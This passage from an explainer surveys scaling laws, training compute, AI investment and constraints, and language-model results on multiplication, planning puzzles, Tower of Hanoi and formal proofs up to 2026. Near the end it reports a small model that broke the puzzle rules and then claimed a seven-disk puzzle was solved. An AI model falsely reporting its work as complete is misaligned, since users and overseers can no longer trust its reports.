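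The constants in the 2022 formula were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the results of 240 training runs off one of the paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. They got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The program that fitted the original constants had stopped too early, and rounding made the published values even less accurate. One clue was that the original margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The table compares the two versions.

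| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The old constants give 1.81 after the first hundredfold increase, slightly below the corrected value for a perfect predictor. The main advice still holds, and the correction fits it better, since the corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used. But the correction also shows how uncertain the far end of the curve is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local, empirical models whose slopes can differ between sets of experiments.

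### Why loss does not directly predict ability

A tiny difference in loss can mean a large difference in ability. Gwern compares a model that always picks the right pronoun for a character with one that guesses between "he" and "she". Only the first writes text that makes sense, yet the two models' losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character, because pronouns are a small part of any text.

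Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The 2022 formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. But Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

A network can also have a low loss and still be weak at the kind of task where theorists expect a ceiling. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide network with six layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48, and concluded that a network's shape hardly matters. But if Merrill and Sabharwal's formulas for tracking shuffled objects hold that far beyond the experiments, the wide network could follow about 45 shuffles and the deep one about 10,000. Ordinary text seldom requires following 45 shuffles or working out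 the parity of a long string, so being unable to do either barely raises a network's loss.

The scaling laws therefore support a prediction about money and loss, but anyone who wants to know which abilities the money buys has to test for them. Even a rough ranking by size can mislead. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used for a model before, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

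### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, companies have put much of their extra compute into two other things. One is reinforcement learning, the method that taught agents to navigate buildings. A language model already trained to predict text writes a chain of thought and an answer to, say, a maths problem. A program checks the answer, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely.

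The Chinese company DeepSeek measured the effect of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems from AIME, a hard American contest for school students, before this training and 71 per cent after it. The number of parameters stayed the same, and the model had no worked solutions to copy. The gain is far larger than the loss formula would lead one to expect from a modest increase in compute.

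The method requires problems whose answers a program can check and that the model sometimes solves. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a company pays for about 1,000 chains of thought to get one reward. If the model never solves it, there is nothing to reinforce. Returns also diminish, as they did for DD-PPO's navigation agents.

Companies also use more compute on each question, by letting the model write longer chains of thought or try several times. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its first reasoning model, o1, got 74 per cent of the AIME problems right with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts used 64 times as much computation and raised the score by 9 percentage points, to 83 per cent. Picking the best of 1,000 attempts with a trained scoring program raised it to 93 per cent.

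Repeated attempts pay off better when a program can recognise a right answer. If a model succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5 per cent, then 14 attempts give a 51 per cent chance of at least one success, and 90 give a 99 per cent chance. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. Voting on the most common answer makes results worse when one particular mistake is more common than the correct answer.

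Epoch AI tracks general progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. For scale, eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Reasoning models also had newer data and other improvements, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. But an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an advance as the transformer.

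Longer answers would be unaffordable if prices had not fallen. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on that level.

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index, real tasks from its own work. Its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it sets for employees.

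### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. The round figures used earlier gave $700 million because they were based on chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, whereas these estimates imply 57 per cent. Five years before, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $5 million, by Gwern's estimate. Grok 4's training therefore used about 1,600 times as much compute and cost about 100 times as much. It remains the largest run with a public estimate, but xAI's statements about it were vague, and a larger run may well exist because companies often don't disclose how much compute they use.

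According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year. Most of the growth came from higher spending, although Sutton had expected it to come from falling prices.

Progress has also come from better methods, which let a company reach the same level with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 model results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Over the period, the compute needed fell by a factor of 22,000, while the compute used grew about ten-million-fold. Counted in doublings, better methods provided a little under 40 per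 cent of the combined growth. In image recognition, an earlier analysis by Epoch AI attributed about 45 per cent of progress to algorithms, about 45 per cent to compute and the other 10 to data.

More recent estimates are higher and much less certain. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that his best guess was a tenfold saving every year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This includes savings from better data, which he suspects account for most of it. If compute grows fivefold a year, methods and data together account for about 60 per cent of the growth under his best guess, and for 30 to 70 per cent across his range. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates savings of 16 to 60 times a year, but for the easier task of matching a level that another model has already reached.

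The gains from better methods may not be separable from the gains from more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed recent improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most of them saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested since the older recurrent networks reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate effects. When they compared transformers with recurrent networks at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.

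They attribute 88 per cent of the historical savings they could reconstruct to the move to transformers and Hoffmann's better balance between parameters and data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale, so a company that had stopped buying compute would have gained much less from either. The main weakness of this estimate is that it extrapolates from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to models of 10²³ FLOP. A separate review described by Epoch AI supports the link to compute, finding that the most important past advances needed a lot of it to develop and test.

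### The investment

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The total is up to $740 billion, as much as 80 per cent more than in 2025. The Next Web, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), counts more than $3 trillion in future commitments by the same four companies and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

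Any single training run accounts for very little of this spending. Training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about a thousandth of what the four companies spent in 2025. Most of the chips serve customers, run experiments or belong to companies that don't build leading models. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), because people use more AI as it gets cheaper.

The companies that train the models have grown even faster. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training, and had revenue of $4.5 billion.

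### What could stop the growth

Electric power is one of the easiest limits for money to relieve, though it looks like the hardest. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Running it at full load for a year would take $0.8 to $1.9 billion of electricity, at the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch assumes for Grok 4. Owners can therefore pay well above the normal price to get power sooner. xAI did so in Memphis, where mobile gas turbines supplied most of the electricity for Grok 4's training. The drawbacks included about 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide emissions. Epoch finds that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years.

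The largest data centre known in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, 28 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A site that Meta plans to expand to 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028 could provide about 70 times Grok 4's training compute in the same time. A company could therefore make the next large increase in compute with existing technology if it were willing to devote a whole data centre to one training run.

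Chip supply is a tighter limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. This is close to what the spending figures imply, since 80 per cent more money and 49 per cent more performance per dollar would buy about 2.7 times as much computing power. But training compute for leading models has grown fivefold a year. At these rates, a training run's share of the world's new capacity would double each year, rising from 5 per cent to 100 per cent in a little over four years. Epoch AI expects growth at the top companies to slow once they use most of the supply. According to its *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Money can relieve these too, but only as fast as suppliers can build factories.

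Money can't buy more of the text people wrote in the past. Longterm Wiki, citing Epoch AI, puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that companies will use it up between 2026 and 2032. Under one of Hoffmann's methods, the best amount of training text for a model with 10 trillion parameters is 292 trillion tokens, and training that model would take 1.75 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is slightly more than Colossus 2 could do in nine months, so the supply of text and the largest computer would limit models to about the same size.

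Companies can work around this shortage by reusing good text, as DeepMind did when it trained Chinchilla on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, or by having models write new text. They can also use reinforcement learning, which trains models on problems with checkable answers instead of finished text, and pay experts to write the problems. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. Money can therefore relieve the shortage in maths and programming, but it will help much less in subjects where nobody can write a program to mark the answers.

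The length of a training run has an economic limit. Suppose a company needs a model by a fixed date and must choose its chips and methods when training starts. Starting earlier gives it more time but older technology. If technology improves by a factor of eᵍ a year, a run of T years achieves an amount proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

This is greatest when T = 1/g. If chips and methods together improve 3.8-fold a year, the best length for a run is nine months, and faster progress makes it shorter. Epoch AI also estimates about nine months, and expects leading runs to reach that length around 2027. Those runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. Once they stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless companies spend more to add parallel chips at a faster rate.

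Finance underlies the other limits. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025, it will be about $6 billion in 2027, $74 billion in 2029 and $257 billion in 2030. Companies of this size can easily spend $6 billion, but $257 billion for a single model is more than any of them planned to spend on everything in 2026.

There are already signs of financial strain. The Next Web reports that Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than they take in. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread, and warned that share prices depend on AI earning the profits investors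 expect. More borrowing can postpone this limit, but only customers paying enough to cover the cost can remove it.

If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as chips got cheaper, by 49 per cent a year at the rate seen since 2023. A tenfold increase, which takes about 17 months at the recent pace, would then take almost six years. Better methods and data could make up some of the difference, but less if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest savings in compute depend on scale.

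## Language models on puzzles, plans and proofs, 2022 to 2026

A lower loss doesn't show that a language model can multiply, plan or prove theorems, so researchers test these skills directly. Between 2022 and 2025 several groups took poor results as signs of a built-in limit. Newer models have since beaten specialised planning programs and helped to prove new mathematical results.

### Multiplication and the zebra puzzle

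In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) chose three tasks that require combining the answers to smaller problems. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and, for instance, who owns the zebra. The third was picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking any two that are next to each other in the list. For the list 3, 5, 4, the right choice is 3 and 4.

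OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59 per cent of the time and two four-digit numbers 4 per cent of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). It solved all the puzzles with two houses and two attributes per house, 10 per cent of those with four of each, and none with five of each, the size of the original 1962 puzzle.

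To test whether lack of practice explained this, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit problems, but not four-digit by three-digit ones. The model then solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had practised, but only 2 per cent of four-digit by three-digit problems. Training it to write out the steps of long multiplication didn't help with larger numbers either. The researchers also kept training long after the scores had levelled off, spending $50,000 on plain answers and $40,000 on written steps, but results on larger problems still didn't improve.

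The models had learned shortcuts. The last digit of 387 × 652 depends only on 7 × 2, and rounding both numbers gives the first digit, so a wrong answer can still begin and end correctly. Dziri and her colleagues concluded that transformers match fragments of calculations from their training data and may be inherently limited on tasks with many dependent steps.

The experiments are good evidence of a limit on what networks learn, but not on what they can represent. Multiplication lies within TC0, so a fixed number of layers doesn't rule it out. A small change can also greatly affect what a network learns. Quanta Magazine describes how Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland marked each digit's position within its number. A transformer trained on 20-digit additions then added 100-digit numbers with 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 3 per cent without the marks.

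The magazine nevertheless speaks of "hard limits", mostly because of theorems about chains of look-ups. To find the birth date of Chopin's father, for example, a model has to look up who the father was and then when he was born. In December 2024 Binghui Peng and colleagues proved that a transformer with a given number of layers must fail at some such chains once the input is long enough. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that for a 28-layer model, the number of tokens required would have more than 10³⁴ digits. The theorem is correct, but it can't explain a mistake on any text that could exist.

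### Stacking blocks

In Blocksworld, a standard planning test, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time. This is a form of reachability, where each arrangement is a point on a map and each move is a road. Three blocks have 13 arrangements and ten have about 59 million, so mapping every arrangement is impossible for larger problems.

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University included Blocksworld in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly, though most problems had five blocks or fewer and needed no more than eight moves. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a preliminary test in which people's success rate at finding the best plan was only 70 per cent.

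By September 2024 the best ordinary language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, solved 63 per cent of 600 problems with three to five blocks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) also disguised the problems by renaming the blocks and moves. The logic stayed the same, so the change would not have affected a system that used only the logic, but no ordinary model solved even 5 per cent of the disguised problems. When the prompt explained the new names, GPT-4 still solved only 10 per cent.

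OpenAI's newly released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, solved 98 per cent of the ordinary problems, 53 per cent of the disguised ones and 37 per cent of a version that used random strings as names. It solved only 24 per cent of problems with 6 to 20 blocks that needed at least 20 moves. It labelled 27 per cent of impossible problems as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54 per cent. It took 40 seconds per ordinary problem and cost $42 per hundred. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

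The gap has since closed on a much harder test. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved, including results for models released after the paper's first version.

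| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. Random names lowered the score of every model that could solve any problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by only 6 per cent. In four of the domains, Gemini's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the familiar puzzle behind the random names, so some of that performance may come from memory. In the other four, its reasoning never showed this, yet it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names.

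These results overturn the conclusion that language models can't plan. The early tests measured only particular models, and the models that later did well had additional training in reasoning.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known case for a ceiling came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted tests whose difficulty they could adjust precisely and whose every step a program could check. They used four puzzles:

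- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The solver has to move the n − 1 smaller disks aside, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 in all.
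- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces in a row swap sides by sliding into the single gap or jumping over one piece of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the block-stacking task described above.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did at least as well as the others and used fewer tokens. Long reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero.

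Two results seemed to show that the models were failing for reasons beyond the difficulty of the puzzles. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Models also failed at about the same size on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt included the complete solution method and they only had to carry it out.

Claude was also inconsistent. It made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th with twelve. In River Crossing with three pairs, it made about four correct moves of the 11 required. The researchers suspected that the model had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Newspapers including The Guardian and The Wall Street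 Journal covered the story.

### The replies and the rejoinders

Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply objects to the limit on output length, the use of unsolvable puzzles and the demand for a complete list of moves.

A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 12-disk solution, which needs about 41,000 tokens, but not the 13-disk solution, which needs about 82,000. But most models failed before nine disks, where the full solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models stopped early to keep their answers short. One model's output included the sentence "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

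The evidence is against this explanation for puzzles of moderate size. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but pointed out that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around the 40th. Stopping early would not produce an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no cut-off answers in its Hanoi experiments. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues removed the problem of length by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but it still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did even worse. They rarely broke the rules, but often moved the same disks back and forth without making progress.

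Lawsen rightly objected that the Apple researchers had counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The researchers removed these puzzles and replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards anyway. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, because very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

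Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. The programs were nearly always correct and took under 5,000 tokens, though he couldn't afford enough trials for firm statistics. The models could evidently produce the method, so their failures came from carrying it out.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

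Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and a mistake on one move doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on another. Its chance of completing m moves without an error is

pᵐ

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of solving it without a mistake. At 99.99 per cent, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

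| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% | 97% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 35% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so the chance of getting every move right falls to roughly its square. A model with a steady error rate of 1 per cent per move therefore solves most five-disk puzzles but hardly any with nine disks, and this looks like a sudden collapse on a graph. Much of Apple's Hanoi result could come from such small errors rather than from reasoning breaking down at a particular size.

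Small errors don't explain the failures in the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, or the run that went wrong sooner with twelve disks than with ten. They aren't inevitable either. To test whether random choices caused the mistakes, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18 per cent when its choices were random. The formula also assumes that a model never notices and corrects a mistake. Lawsen objects that arguments of this kind assume models can't recognise their own limits and adapt to them, for example by cutting a long answer short.

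### A million moves without a mistake

The table suggests that a 20-disk puzzle requires an error rate below one in a million, which no model was known to have in 2025. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning. Their system, MAKER, treats every move as a separate task:

1. A program gives the model the current position, the previous move and the general strategy, and asks for the next move and the position after it.
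2. The program discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with one in a thousand for shorter ones.
3. It asks again until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and then passes the new position on to the next call.

If the correct answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins with a lead of k votes is

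1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes, so the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly is 99.9 per cent. The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. The full run contained no errors. It needed at least three answers per move, more than three million in all, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

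Voting could have failed if the model repeated its mistakes on the same positions, but in two test runs on 10,000 random positions, no position produced an error both times. The method is harder to use outside puzzles because someone has to split the task into small steps whose results a program can compare. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could plan a million steps by itself. It does show that errors don't have to pile up until a long task fails, because repeating an unreliable step and voting on the results can make it reliable at a modest cost.

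### When written steps help

MAKER puts each step in a separate call, whereas a chain of thought keeps all the steps in one text. Kurtulush measured how much those written steps contribute. Three models, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered questions from five standard tests under two conditions. In one they had to answer at once, usually within 32 or 64 tokens, and in the other they could write out their reasoning in up to 2,048 tokens.

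Writing out the steps raised models' scores on two maths tests by 54 to 68 percentage points. The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, went from 23 to 91 per cent on school word problems. The gain was largest on problems with the most steps. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 54 to 98 per cent on one-step word problems, and from 7 to 93 per cent on those that take seven or more. Changing the names and numbers in the problems left the gain about the same, so the models were not simply recalling answers.

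Written steps raised scores by only 0 to 5 points on two tests that mostly require knowledge, where Kurtulush had expected them to do harm. They did clear harm only in programming, where the smallest model's score fell from 74 to 46 per cent, while the largest model's rose from 62 to 85. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop.

The theory of a fixed number of layers predicts this pattern. But a model that writes more tokens also uses more compute, and the experiment can't separate the two. The scores on the knowledge tests may also be high because the questions were in the training data.

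### Proofs in 2026

Proofs are a stricter test than puzzles, because a long argument fails if a single step is wrong. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 100 per cent on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 100 per cent, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (July 2026). Olympiad organisers already know the answers, so these scores don't show whether a system can find something new.

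On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on more than 370 research problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Readers have to check the other papers for mistakes themselves.

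Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a program can check every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, introduced in 2013, spares mathematicians much of the labour of rechecking their work. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted in September that mathematicians had begun to publish Lean code as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing an explanation of it.

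Later in October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in the theory of computation. It concerns 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The hypothesis was that any method needs time that grows at least as fast as cⁿ, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed number above 1. OpenAI's result came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and says an internal Claude model found its core without human input.

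The refutation also undermines many proofs that other problems are hard, because those proofs assumed the hypothesis. It does not affect van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about learning human-like behaviour, which needs only the weaker assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast methods. The new result leaves that assumption open.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had made progress on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

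Three months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a more general version, which he had found with Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. The next day independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof checkers that it proves the hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists what they had to establish: that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code runs, that it proves this statement, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean.

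Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than OpenAI's manuscripts, most of which came from single prompts. But it answers a doubt about those manuscripts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), points out that a model that attempts 4,000 problems may solve only those that happen to suit it, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035.

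### Whether tools count

Several of these results depended on ordinary programs. Lawsen let models write one, MAKER used one to count votes, and Alpöge and Claude relied on a proof checker. Shojaee and colleagues don't count such help as reasoning. Programs that solve the four puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a model can produce one from memory. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who complains about solving an integral by hand when software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands.

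This objection is sound against Lawsen's test, which shows that the models can reproduce a standard program but not that they can follow it for 255 moves. It is also sound against crediting a model with planning when the model only translates the problem and Fast Downward finds the plan. It doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no proof to remember, and a proof checker only accepts or rejects steps and doesn't supply the ideas.

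A checker adds reliability. Suppose a model gets one line in a hundred wrong and cannot tell which. Its chance of writing 17 million correct lines is about 1 in 10⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰. If a checker rejects each wrong line at once and the model tries again, it needs about 17.2 million attempts. The example is simplified, since a correct line in a real proof may not help to complete it, but it shows why language models have advanced so far in mathematics while making mistakes that a calculator never would.

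Tools can also make up for a weakness in a network's design. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained recurrent networks to use an external search command on a reasoning task, and the networks then solved problems on graphs with 1,000 points, far larger than those in their training.

Whether these results count against a built-in ceiling depends on the claim. MAKER's success doesn't refute the claim that a transformer by itself can't carry out long procedures reliably, because that claim concerns only what happens inside the transformer. The claim that machines built on neural networks will never be reliable at logic covers the whole system, and it is false wherever a program can check the work. Comparisons with the brain should allow outside help to both people and machines, or to neither. People do long multiplication on paper and ask colleagues to check their proofs, and few could make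 1,023 Hanoi moves in their heads.

### What still fails

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 planning problems. In Rovers, where the solver coordinates several vehicles, it solved 16 of 45, while LAMA, an older planning program, solved 34. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it solved 15, while the best planning program solved 22. Any valid plan counted as a solution. Corrêa and colleagues write that conventional programs keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. Conventional programs also run on a single processor core, often for a few seconds, while the language models need clusters of expensive chips and far more energy.

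Small models remain unreliable at keeping track of basic puzzle states. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks in which Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, made 22 correct moves and then broke the rules by putting a large disk on a smaller one. Its output continued to move 63 and ended with a statement that the puzzle was solved, although a solution takes at least 127 moves.

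OpenAI's model made no reported progress on more than 90 per cent of the mathematics problems it received. Even a proof that a computer accepts may be of little use to people. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, cited by Torres, expects that extracting the ideas from the code will take years.

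## Language models on maps, mazes and unfamiliar games, 2023 to 2026

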